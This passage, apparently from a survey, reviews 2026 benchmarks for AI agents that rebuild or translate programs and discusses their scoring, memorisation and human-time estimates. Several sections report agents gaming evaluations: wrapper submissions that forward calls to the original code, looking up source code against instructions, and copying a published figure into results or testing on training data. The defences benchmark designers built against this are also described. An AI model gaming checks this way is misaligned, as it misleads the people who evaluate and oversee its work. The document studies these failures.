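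Newer agents also work for longer. GPT-5.4 averaged 36 minutes per task, close to the times in RepoMod-Bench, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 3 hours and 20 minutes. However, GPT-6 Astra achieved a high score in just under an hour per task, and it processed 19 million tokens per task, compared with 352 million for Sonnet 5.5.

Exact translations are still rare. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of the 120 command-line tasks, but according to Vals AI, only Claude Fable 5 passed every test on any task, and it did so on six.

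Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests and a new harness. Three models had overall scores on the old version of 69.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5), 66.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 67.7% (GPT-6 Astra). On the new version, they score 86.9%, 81.0% and 80.6% respectively, according to Vals AI's announcements page, *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. The models had not changed, so the gains of 13 to 17 points come from the new tests and harness. These gains are about as large as the gap between Claude Code and Codex CLI on RepoMod-Bench.

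## Mid-2026: rebuilding programs without their source code

RepoMod-Bench's agents could score well without translating anything, by wrapping the original code or finding existing translations online. Three benchmarks released between April and June 2026 withhold the source code. In MirrorCode and ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but not its code. RepoZero gives the agent a written description of a library's functions instead of a program to run.

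Without the source code, an agent has no files or functions to transliterate, so it has to design the new program itself. It also has to work out the original program's behaviour by experiment. In the notation used earlier for functional equivalence, the agent picks inputs x₁ to xₙ, observes obs(P, x₁) to obs(P, xₙ), and has to infer what P does with every other input.

The midpoint function shows how much harder this is. An agent that can read `(a + b) // 2` can look up how Python rounds, but one that can only run the function has to try a negative, odd sum such as −10 + 3, which it will do only if it suspects that rounding matters. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) found that four models used 23% to 34% of their actions to run or inspect the original program.

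### How MirrorCode works

MirrorCode comes from the research institute Epoch AI and from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its 25 command-line programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics, and agents rebuild them in six languages. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program with any arguments but cannot read its file. The agent also gets documentation and a set of example tests, but it has no internet access, so it cannot look up the original's code or download libraries.

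The harness is a simple loop with a shell, a file editor and a tool that scores the agent's current program against the visible tests without ending the session. When the session record grows too long for the model, the harness condenses it so the agent can continue. The scoring tool matters because it lets a MirrorCode agent check at any time how many visible tests still fail. RepoMod-Bench's agents had no such check and often stopped early.

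Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, some taken from the original test suites and real-world data and others generated with a language model's help. The new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent that stores the expected answers in a lookup table will fail. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test.

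To stop agents from submitting wrappers around the original program, the evaluators copy the agent's code to a separate environment that does not contain that program. The agent cannot bundle a copy either, because it has no permission to read the file. These restrictions are much stronger protection than a rule in a prompt. When the developers told agents to cheat in any way they could, none succeeded against the current harness.

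### The 56% and the gotree case

When MirrorCode launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of its tasks, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as `uuid`. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

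The MirrorCode paper, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports that agents solved 17 of the 25 programs in at least one run each. On four others, the best run passed over 99% of the tests, and no run reached 99% on the remaining four. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. The 17 programs are 68% of the total, which is higher than the 56% because a program counts as solved here if any model solved it once.

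The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI reports that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a little-used command for date annotations. The developers call this near-perfect, but the task still counts as unsolved because scoring is all-or-nothing, as it is in CRUST-Bench. This makes a program with so many tests hard to solve. An agent that passed each test independently with probability 2,000/2,001 would have about a 37% chance of passing them all.

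Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt the 61,000-line pkl, Apple's configuration language, but The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. Both could be right if pkl is a large task and Opus 4.7 fell slightly short of 100% on it, as the agents did on gotree.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that most of the programs are collections of standard, independent functions with little architecture, which suits language models. A Hacker News commenter raised the same doubt about gotree. The objection is partly right for a toolkit of 40 commands, since an agent can write and test most of them separately. It is weaker for pkl, because the parts of a language interpreter depend heavily on one another. Line counts are also an uncertain guide to difficulty. Clark lists `qsv_select`, which selects and reorders columns in a table, at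 87,000 lines, so the count probably includes a lot of code that the task doesn't require.

### How long a person would need

The developers estimate that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times as long as Opus 4.7 took.

Nobody seems to have timed a person on these tasks. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main engineer, said on Epoch AI's podcast before the launch that the time estimates were guesses. He thought an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild a 16,000-line program that converts Markdown text to web pages, but called this "extremely speculative". Even a simple program can take a long time to rebuild because every detail of the output must match. On Hacker News, a MirrorCode developer offered to bet that an average computer science student could not rebuild the calendar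 program `cal` in three days and pass all 1,365 of its tests.

"Weeks of human work" is therefore a reasonable description of gotree, but the estimates are too rough to say precisely how much faster the agent was.

### The leaderboard uses different settings

Epoch AI's current leaderboard is not comparable with the results in the paper:

| Setting | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | 15 medium and large programs |
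| Languages | Six for small and medium programs | Two per program, usually Go and Ada |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

The leaderboard drops the easiest programs, which should lower scores, and allows ten times as many tokens for medium programs, which should raise them. It includes Ada because models have seen relatively little Ada code in training. Each model makes three attempts at each of 30 tasks, and its score is the average rate of perfect solutions across the 15 programs. With so few programs, the standard error could be as high as 13 percentage points, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

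Epoch AI released 22 of the 25 programs and kept three private. The leaderboard includes two of the private ones, whose tests are less likely to end up in a future model's training data.

### ProgramBench: 200 programs and no visible tests

Researchers at Meta, with colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, published ProgramBench in May 2026. Its 200 programs range from 212 lines to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635, and include FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The agent may write in any language, cannot see the tests, and is limited to six hours and 1,000 steps.

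An agent with access to the source code wrote most of the tests by running the original program on many inputs, and it used line coverage to find code the tests had not reached. In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests covered 79.7% of lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. To find tests that check too little, Yang and colleagues ran the suites against a dummy program that does nothing useful. The dummy passed 18.5% of the tests from an early version of the process and 3.7% after the researchers added automatic checks on the assertions. They then deleted the tests the dummy had passed.

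None of the nine models rebuilt a program perfectly. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Six days after the paper's date, Lieret (2026) announced the first perfect solution in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 solved one task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

ProgramBench also shows what agents build when they have no original code to imitate. Among the runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median solution had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The agents wrote far fewer but longer functions. Their solutions are probably shorter partly because they lack features, since they could fail up to a quarter of the tests. But the agents also tended to put everything in one or two files, which suggests that removing the source does not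 by itself lead to good design.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is an improved version with 50 tasks and added checks for duplicate tests and unfair requirements. Yang and colleagues had already audited the original 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation.

### RepoZero: rebuilding from a description

*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on libraries, which have no command line to experiment with. The agent receives a specification of the library's functions and four example tests, and has to rebuild the library in another language without outside packages. The benchmark has 400 tasks from Python to JavaScript and 200 from C or C++ to Rust. It is closer to translation than the other two benchmarks in that the target language always differs from the original.

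To build a task, the researchers had a language model write a file that calls 1 to 20 of the library's functions, along with 60 sets of test inputs. They ran every test 20 times on the original library and dropped any that crashed or whose output varied, which left about 40 tests per file on average. An agent passes the task if its library's output matches the original's on every test. Since each file uses only a few functions, a pass doesn't show that the agent rebuilt the rest of the library.

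Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. It passed 54.7% of the Python-to-JavaScript tasks and 47.6% of the C-to-Rust tasks with the Mini-SWE-Agent harness, and 51.5% and 44.6% with OpenHands. About 40% of the agents' programs that ran produced different output from the original, which is more evidence that a translation may build and run but still be wrong. Some agents submitted code that failed the four example tests in their instructions.

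### Have the models seen the programs before?

All three benchmarks use open-source programs, so the models have probably seen much of the original code during training, and cutting off internet access cannot stop them from remembering it. ProgramBench's instructions, reprinted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), require agents to rebuild the program from its behaviour even if they recognise it. Nobody can check whether a model has followed this instruction, because remembered code may leave no trace in the record of its work.

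MirrorCode's developers screened their programs for signs that models had memorised the code. Epoch AI reports that agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild programs that showed evidence of memorisation. This is good evidence that memorisation does not explain most of the scores, because it suggests that memorising a program is neither necessary nor sufficient for rebuilding it.

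The results do not show how much memorisation helped. A model that cannot reproduce a program's code may still have learned its design, or an algorithm from similar software. The programs that models had memorised but failed to rebuild may also have been harder than the others. Separating these effects would take many memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty, and MirrorCode has only 25 programs in total. The developers expect the results to hold for unseen code, but testing this directly would require a program whose code has never been public.

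Another approach is to require a different language from the original's, so that a model cannot just repeat the code it remembers. When Yang and colleagues did this on ProgramBench, scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, stayed about the same for most other models, and rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models. The results are hard to interpret because the rule also changed which languages the models chose. Python's share of the solutions rose from 36% to 51%, and some models may be better at Python. RepoZero always requires a change of language, but a model could still remember an existing port, such as the Go version of jq in RepoMod-Bench.

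Vetto argues that exposure matters less than it seems, because a model that has read some code may still be unable to reproduce it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often cannot say what B is. The analogy is plausible, but it is not a measurement.

Internet access makes the problem much worse. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for three of the models, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so the true rates are uncertain. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later reported agents gaming the benchmark even without an internet connection.

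### Hours against days

Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks on MirrorCode and none on ProgramBench. Part of the gap may come from differences in the programs and tests, but the agents also did very different amounts of work. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task and $251 on MirrorCode's gotree task. One run on a large MirrorCode task cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, which would exceed the leaderboard's current seven-day limit.

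A higher limit would have made little difference on ProgramBench. Agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of runs and ran out of time in the rest. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 model calls per task and usually wrote nearly all of its code in one step. Agents on RepoMod-Bench also left most of their four hours unused. Spending more did not guarantee a better result. Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per ProgramBench task, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, and came close to a perfect score about half as often.

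What agents seem to need is a large budget together with a way to find out what is still wrong. RepoZero has the most direct evidence, because its researchers ran the same model, DeepSeek V3.1, with and without extra rounds of testing and repair. In each round, a testing agent wrote new tests, ran the original library to get the correct answers, and passed any failures to the coding agent. The table shows pass rates for Python to JavaScript:

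| Rounds of testing and repair | OpenHands | Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 43.8% |
| One | 36.2% | 45.7% |
| Two | 42.9% | 52.1% |

The extra rounds gave the agents the correct answers as well as more computing time, so the gains do not come from the budget alone. OpenHands improved enough to nearly match Mini-SWE-Agent's first attempt.

It is still unclear how much more an agent can do with a larger budget. Before the launch, Adamczewski said that the best agents could not finish programs of pkl's size within about a billion tokens, and guessed that they would succeed with more. Opus 4.7's later work on pkl fits that guess, but a better model may have mattered as much as extra tokens. The 19-day run shows that an agent can keep going for a very long time, but not that it makes progress throughout.

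### Translation with the source in hand

A translator has everything a MirrorCode agent has, plus the source code. An agent that can rebuild a 16,000-line program almost perfectly without the code should therefore be able to translate one of that size, given a similar budget and similar feedback. Failing to rebuild a program is much weaker evidence that an agent can't translate it, because an agent that could not work out ruff's behaviour from outside might do so by reading the code.

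MirrorCode's visible tests and scoring tool would work as well in a translation benchmark. Some tests should stay hidden, since Reboot's interpreters passed every test their agents could see and failed many others. Scoring the submission without the original program present would stop simple wrappers around it, but a translator has the source and could bundle a compiled copy. Someone must therefore inspect the submitted code too.

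Memorising the original program matters less in translation because the agent is given the source code. The remaining risk is that the model remembers an existing translation into the target language. ProgramBench's findings about code structure may not apply to translation, because a translator can follow the original's layout.

Tests can be stricter for an agent that translates code than for one that rebuilds a program without its source. A translator can find an undocumented option by reading the source, so a hidden test for it is fair. A benchmark like MirrorCode should leave such options out, because an agent that never sees the code has no fair way to discover them.

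## August 2026: checking that the migration happened, then searching for differences

An agent that returns the source program unchanged passes every behavioural test, so adding more tests won't catch it. Hong and colleagues designed SWE Refactor Bench, released in August 2026, to detect such submissions.

In a migration, every test already passes when the agent starts, so passing tests at the end don't show that the agent changed anything. Bug-fixing benchmarks don't have this problem because, as in SWE-bench, the best known of them, at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it.

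Hong and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a finished migration. First, the new stack (the language, framework, platform or build tools that a program relies on) must build the program, and the old stack must be gone from both the repository and the build. Second, the program must behave exactly as before. Behavioural tests can check only the second condition. The researchers call it "blindness" when a repository passes all the tests without having migrated.

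### The tasks

SWE Refactor Bench has 20 migrations of real open-source projects, including SQLite, zlib and libsodium, with 867,062 lines of code in total. Seven of them translate a codebase into another programming language, and their source programs have between 4,393 and 39,842 lines. Of the other 13, seven change a framework, three move a program to a new platform and three replace the build tools.

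The researchers started from migrations that a maintainer would consider overdue, then looked for projects where the only work was that migration. They required that the old stack shape the program's design and that other software depend on the program's interface.

One task is to translate cmark, which has 22,619 lines of C, into Rust. Cmark is the reference program for CommonMark, a standard version of the Markdown text format. The agent has 30 hours to produce the same shared library, static library and command-line tool without any external packages. C programs must still be able to call the new library through the old header file. Rust parsers for CommonMark already exist, but according to the researchers none offers cmark's binary interface, so copying one would not be enough. The researchers also reduced each project's version history to a single commit, in case an old commit described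 a similar migration.

### Three checks in a row

A submission goes through an audit of its code, then a fixed set of behavioural checks, then a search for any remaining differences.

The audit consists of 136 project-specific questions. The eight for cmark include whether any C remains in the build, whether the submission links to a prebuilt binary, and whether the implementation is really in Rust. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and judges each question three times, and the majority verdict counts. It must cite evidence when it fails a submission, and one failed question brings the score to zero. The audit is meant to catch C files copied under a new suffix, half-finished rewrites that still call the old code, and Rust that only forwards calls to the original. Codex CLI had submitted such forwarding wrappers on an early version of RepoMod-Bench.

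There are 130,118 fixed checks in total, ranging from 113 for the routing engine GraphHopper to 21,769 for Conduit, an example web application. Before using a task, the researchers run the original program against its own checks and reject the set-up if any check fails. This removes plainly broken checks, but a correct translation could still fail a check that the original passes.

In the last stage, six coding agents called verifiers each get both versions of the code and one hour to find something the original does and the translation does not. Five have an assigned area, such as the library's binary interface, and the sixth can look anywhere. A difference counts only if the verifier submits a program that passes on the original and fails on the translation, and the failure recurs three times. This rule excludes flaky tests and most of the hallucinated differences that misled MatchFixAgent.

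Each task also lists differences that do not count. For cmark, the verifiers may not use the internal layout of data in memory, behaviour that the original also gets wrong, or a test that detects which version it is running on. Without these limits, a verifier could report harmless differences like those a fuzzer finds when it calls a function with impossible inputs.

ACToR also uses an agent that searches for counterexamples, but the translating agent sees each one and repairs the code. Here the search begins only after submission, so it is used only to evaluate the translation.

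### The scoring formula

Let s be the number of verifiers that find no counterexample. Each pair of square brackets equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The score is

S = [audit passed] × [every fixed check passed] × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6).

| Submission | Audit | Fixed checks | Verifiers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete translation that fails one of 10,271 fixed checks | 1 | 0 | Do not run | 0 |
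| Complete translation that passes every fixed check and survives four of six verifiers | 1 | 1 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 | 0.8 |
| Original program, handed back unchanged | 0 | 1 | Do not run | 0 |

A submission scores 1 and counts as accepted if none of the six verifiers finds a difference, and it scores 0.4 if all six do. The researchers multiply this score by the audit result because matching behaviour should earn nothing if the agent did not do the migration. The score rises with the number of verifiers that find no difference because a failed search is only evidence of equivalence, and six failed searches are stronger evidence than one.

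### Where the 520 runs ended

Hong and colleagues tested eight models at various levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Each of the 26 resulting configurations tried every task once.

| Outcome | All 520 runs | 182 language rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one fixed check | 150 | 73 |
| Failed the audit but passed every fixed check | 30 | 9 |
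| Passed the audit but failed a fixed check | 252 | 88 |
| Passed both, but a verifier found a counterexample | 60 | 8 |
| Accepted | 28 | 4 |

Of the 520 runs, 340 passed the audit, 88 of those also passed every fixed check, and 28 of those passed all six verifiers. An evaluator using only the fixed checks would have reported 118 perfect migrations, over four times as many as the full process accepted.

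Thirteen of the 20 tasks were not solved by any model. Nine of the 28 accepted runs were on the smallest project, an 803-line file-upload server that had to change web frameworks but stay in Go. The mean score out of 100 was 31.4 for build tool migrations, 17.2 for platform migrations, 12.0 for framework migrations and 5.6 for language migrations.

Claude Opus 5, at its second-highest effort setting, had the best score, 47.0, although it passed 92.8% of the fixed checks on average. Five of its 20 runs earned full marks, and six lost points to the verifiers. The other nine scored zero, eight because they failed a fixed check and one because of the audit. Kimi K3 passed slightly more of the checks, 93.9%, but scored only 19.5, and DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 90.7% and scored 7.0. The three models' average pass rates are within 3.2 points of each other, but their results on the stricter score span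 40 points.

### The seven language rewrites

Of the 182 language-rewrite runs, 100 passed the audit. Of those 100, 12 passed every fixed check, and four of those 12 also passed the verifiers' checks. Each row of this table covers 26 runs.

| Project | Languages | Lines | Passed the audit | Also passed every fixed check | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmark | C to Rust | 22,619 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
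| zlib | C to Java | 22,732 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| sqlparse | Python to Go | 4,393 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| acorn | JavaScript to Rust | 9,571 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| go-yaml | Go to Zig | 11,967 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| jsonnet | C++ to C# | 39,842 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| JSONata | JavaScript to TypeScript | 9,247 | 14 | 3 | 3 |

Three of the four accepted runs translated JavaScript into TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type annotations added. The other six tasks involve languages that differ much more from each other, and the agents produced one accepted translation in 156 runs on those tasks.

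Program length does not explain the results within this group. The shortest program, sqlparse, had no clean runs on the fixed checks, while the longest, jsonnet, had one. Each language pair has only one project, so it is unclear whether sqlparse is hard because of the program itself or because of the translation from Python to Go.

### A transliteration that passed every test

The cmark runs show what the audit adds and where it is open to dispute. In one run, Claude Opus 5 produced a Rust version that passed all 4,184 fixed checks. The model had removed the C code, and the build compiled none. The Rust version passed seven of the eight audit questions but failed the one about whether Rust was the implementation, because it copied the C program's layout field by field in unsafe Rust, with the same names and hand-managed pointers. The judge reached the same verdict in all three readings, and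 the run scored zero.

Four other cmark runs passed every fixed check and failed the audit on that question alone. The six runs that passed the audit each failed at least one fixed check. On this project, at least, only the agents that kept close to the C code, rather than redesigning it, preserved its behaviour.

The five transliterations probably don't belong under "blindness". Read literally, the migration condition requires the new language to build the program and the old language to be gone, and these submissions meet both requirements. The judge also required the agent to redesign how the program manages memory. Hong and colleagues give a good reason for this. People move C to Rust for memory safety, and a program that stays in unsafe Rust gains little of it. But they describe all 30 blind runs as having skipped the migration, even though an agent that rewrote 22,619 lines of C in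 Rust did much more than one that returned the C.

The same rule would also be wrong for other projects. Microsoft deliberately kept the structure of the old TypeScript compiler in its Go version, and the developers of the rav1d video decoder began with unsafe transpiled Rust and cleaned it up later. A benchmark could report a transliteration as a complete but poor translation, and later researchers have measured code quality with separate rubrics.

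### A comma in a date

The go-yaml task asks for a Zig version of a Go library that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. Four runs passed the audit and all 10,271 fixed checks, and the verifiers then broke three of them. One counterexample was this value:

```
2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z
```

The original reads it as a date and time, while the Zig version reads it as ordinary text. Go-yaml uses the date parser in Go's standard library, which accepts either a comma or a full stop before the fraction of a second. As with the rounding in the midpoint example, this behaviour comes from the source language rather than the project's own code, so a translator has to know about it or happen to test it.

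On other tasks the verifiers found differences just as small. In the web server ChartMuseum, one extra space in a request header made the two versions run different code for an upload. When a translated version of SQLite left a certain logging mode, it deleted only one of two temporary files.

Users might never encounter some of these cases, and the score doesn't reflect how likely they are. A submission loses 0.1 whether a verifier finds a crash on ordinary input or the comma. The counterexamples prove that the translations are not equivalent to the originals, but they are less useful for deciding whether a translation is good enough to use.

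### How far to trust the judge

Two software-engineering researchers from outside the project classified 156 runs on six tasks as real migrations or not, using the same questions as the model and without seeing its answers. They agreed with the model on 140 runs (89.7%). Given how often each rater said yes, they would agree about half the time by chance, and correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the two language tasks in the sample, cmark and sqlparse, the researchers agreed with the model on 48 of 52 runs.

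In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model judge rejected a run that the humans accepted. Twelve of those runs would have failed the fixed checks anyway, so at most two lost a positive score because of the judge. In the other two disagreements, the judge passed runs that the humans rejected. One of those failed the fixed checks, and four verifiers found failures in the other.

These figures show that the model applies the questions much as a person would, but the human raters used the same questions, so the figures are not evidence that the questions are right. For example, both the humans and the model rejected most of the cmark runs, but neither had the option of accepting a transliteration as a lower-quality migration.

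GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge, was also one of the eight models tested, so it could have favoured submissions from its own family. It passed 57.1% of the submissions from GPT models and 72.5% of the others. These pass rates show no sign of favouritism, but they don't rule it out, because the submissions differed in quality.

### How far to trust the verifiers

A submission was accepted if none of these six verifiers found a counterexample, and a different six might have found one. Two of them ran on Claude Opus 5 and found counterexamples in 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 submissions that reached them. The four weaker ones found them in 21.6% to 26.1%. The researchers calculate that those four alone would have accepted 46 submissions instead of 28.

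This makes the scores hard to compare over time. If the researchers replace the verifiers with stronger models, an identical submission may score lower next year. If they keep the old verifiers, the test gets weaker relative to the translating agents as those agents improve. The search was also not exhaustive, since verifiers that found nothing stopped after a median of 32.8 minutes of their allotted hour. Those that succeeded took a median of 17.0 minutes.

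Survival still carries some information. If the six had succeeded independently of one another, the chance that a submission survived all of them would be

(1 − 0.557) × (1 − 0.534) × (1 − 0.261) × (1 − 0.250) × (1 − 0.227) × (1 − 0.216) ≈ 0.07.

If the verifiers' successes had been independent, about six of the 88 submissions would have survived, but 28 did. The verifiers tended to break the same submissions, so some translations were probably much closer to their originals than others. The verifiers may also miss the same kinds of differences, in which case some of the 28 survived because no verifier looked in the right place.

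### One run on each task

The researchers ran each configuration only once per task, and chance clearly affects the scores. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, Opus 5 scored 20.5, 28.5, 34.5, 47.0 and 31.0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.0 at high effort, 9.5 at the next level and 28.5 at the maximum. With 20 tasks worth five points each, a few near misses are enough to explain these swings, though more thinking may sometimes do harm. If the 20 tasks are treated as a random sample of possible migrations, the standard error of Opus 5's 47.0 is about 10 points.

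The leaderboard also compares models by their best configuration, which favours models tested in more configurations. Opus 5 had five and Kimi K3 had one. Opus 5 averaged 32.3 over its five, still well above Kimi K3's 19.5, so it probably deserves first place, but its best score of 47.0 overstates its performance.

The benchmark includes seven translation projects, none over 40,000 lines, so it provides little evidence about programs of 50,000 lines or more, where agents did worst in RepoMod-Bench. The models it tested also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

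### From PyTorch to JAX

Researchers working on machine-learning code have dealt with the same shortcut by removing the old software from the test machine. *Converted, Not Equivalent* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents T2J-Bench, in which agents convert code from PyTorch to JAX. Both are Python libraries for building neural networks, so the code stays in Python. The conversion is still a deep change, because PyTorch code usually modifies its data in place, while JAX code consists of functions that return new data, and a compiler optimises those functions.

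The first version, from May 2026, had 45 tasks and a pass-or-fail test in three steps. The converted code had to offer the same interface as the original, compute the same numbers within a fixed tolerance, and then behave the same way over a short training run. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 28.9% of the tasks in one attempt. Its code passed the interface step on 84.4% of tasks, but produced the right numbers on only 39.5% of those.

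One recurring mistake was to return the same value for two separate measures of error. The original program for a model called BLOOM reports them as 12.49 and 0.245, but the converted program returned 0.245 for both. The agents' own checks missed mistakes like this. By those checks, every system succeeded on more than 90% of tasks, but the measured success rates ranged from 0% to 29%.

In 48 of 355 attempts, the code failed when it combined JAX and PyTorch, for instance by passing a PyTorch function an array that wasn't a PyTorch tensor. Some of the supposedly converted programs evidently still called PyTorch.

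A version from October 2026 rules this out. It has 63 tasks, each with about 1,500 to 4,000 lines of source. The agent can run the PyTorch original while it works, but the evaluators run the result on a machine without PyTorch or network access, so any leftover PyTorch call fails. This check is more dependable than asking a model to read the code, and it works because evaluators can leave the PyTorch package out. It would not settle the cmark dispute, because a Rust transliteration runs on a machine without a C compiler.

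The newer version also replaces pass or fail with a continuous score:

R = S × (w_N × N + w_B × B) / (w_N + w_B).

S is the share of structural checks that the code passes, including the check that it does not use PyTorch. N is the average similarity of single computations to the original's, B is the average similarity over whole runs, and the two w's are fixed weights. To compare two single numbers a and b, Song and colleagues use

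1 − 2|a − b| / (|a| + |b|),

with zero as the minimum. Values of 2.0 and 2.1 score 0.95, and BLOOM's 12.49 and 0.245 score 0. A run that exceeds a time limit based on the original's speed also scores 0, so this benchmark, unlike the usual definition of functional equivalence, penalises a translation that is too slow to use.

Among 20 combinations of existing harnesses and models, OpenCode with Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.676 out of 1. The researchers' own harness scored 0.723, and a JAX solution they supplied as a reference scored 0.980.

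Agents can still fake results in other ways after PyTorch is removed. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on moving 20 repositories from PyTorch on graphics chips to JAX on Google's TPU chips. The migrated code has to train a model and reach a result close to the published one, and the agent is not told the target. The result was good enough in 102 cases, but two model judges rejected 56 of them. One agent had written the published figure into its results beside its own, and another had tested its model on the training data. Not all 56 were attempts to cheat, because 21 were cases where the agent broke a rule about which file it could change in a second attempt.

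SWE Refactor Bench's audit rejected a smaller share of the submissions that had passed its fixed checks, 30 of 118. That makes sense, because a wrong method can more easily reach a single target number than reproduce thousands of exact outputs. Opus 5 passed 15 of the 20 XStack tasks, and the seven agents together passed 44 of 140 attempts.

Cai and colleagues argue that the change of hardware is the hard part. In an earlier test on graphics chips alone, GPT-5.5 fully converted 11 of 12 repositories. But a newer model scored only 0.676 on T2J-Bench, which involves no change of hardware, and this is evidence against their argument. The T2J-Bench result deserves more weight because it covers 63 tasks rather than 12 repositories, and because the case for building XStack depends on the simpler task being easy.

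### Should one failed check cost everything?

Hong and colleagues defend their all-or-nothing rule by arguing that a migrated program should be a drop-in replacement, and that a library that is wrong once in a thousand calls will break some program that depends on it. They point to 18 runs that missed exactly one fixed check. Four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks on Conduit and failed the same one, on the address of the front page. The researchers say the change would break bookmarks and shared links. On PyCryptodome, a cryptography library, five models passed 380 of 381 checks and failed the other because they left the package's public description blank.

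These are real faults, and a pass rate of 99.995% would hide them. But a maintainer could probably fix either one in a few minutes after seeing the failed check, and either one gives a run the same score as an agent that wrote nothing. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks and 26% passed all of them. The formula gives zero to the runs that passed at least 99% but not all. All 52 runs on sqlparse and acorn scored zero, so those tasks cannot show which model is better.

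As with gotree's 2,001 tests in MirrorCode, the rule is stricter on tasks with more checks. A translation that passed each check independently with probability 0.9999 would have a 99% chance of passing all 113 of GraphHopper's checks and an 11% chance of passing all 21,769 of Conduit's. The test's strictness therefore depends partly on how many checks the researchers could record.

The formula is also inconsistent, because it penalizes failed fixed checks and verifiers' counterexamples differently, although Hong and colleagues call both decisive. If the fixed checks for go-yaml had included a date with a comma, the faulty Zig version would have scored 0. Because a verifier found the fault instead, the submission loses 0.1 for each verifier that reports a counterexample.

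All-or-nothing scoring can fail a good translation of a program that uses floating-point numbers. PyTorch and JAX add numbers in different orders, which changes the last digits, and no fixed tolerance cleanly separates these differences from small bugs. The reference solution in T2J-Bench passes every strict check on only 52 of the 63 tasks. Some of the other 11 may contain real errors, since the researchers call the solution imperfect. Still, its average score of 0.980 describes its quality better than a count of 11 failures.

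When Song and colleagues let OpenCode continue for a second round, its partial-credit score fell on 22 tasks and rose on seven. A pass-or-fail score would have stayed the same on any of those tasks that failed both times.

But partial scores are hard to interpret. Readers can't tell from an average of 0.676 how many of the converted repositories are usable. A pass rate can also greatly understate the quality of a translation. In RepoMod-Bench, a line counter scored 3.6% because of one off-by-one error.

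A benchmark can give partial credit without rewarding an agent for doing nothing. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark of 100 changes to large codebases, combines weighted criteria, which give partial credit, with must-pass conditions, which cover faults that a maintainer would refuse to merge. Before release, each task's grader must give the reference solution full marks and an untouched repository zero. Nearly half of the tasks also come with deliberately lazy or dishonest solutions that the grader must classify correctly.

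SWE Refactor Bench has most of what it needs for a similar score. Hong and colleagues publish pass rates beside their all-or-nothing scores, but Opus 5's 92.8% pass rate includes every run, even one that passed all the checks without migrating. If runs that failed the audit counted as zero, a nearly finished translation would still get credit but a copy would not.

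## September 2026: the DARPA benchmark for C to Rust, undefined behaviour and unsafe code

SWE Refactor Bench gave a Rust version of cmark a score of zero because it was still written in unsafe Rust, even though it passed every fixed check. Evaluators for DARPA's TRACTOR programme measure behaviour and unsafe code separately, so the same translation would do well on behaviour and badly on unsafe code.

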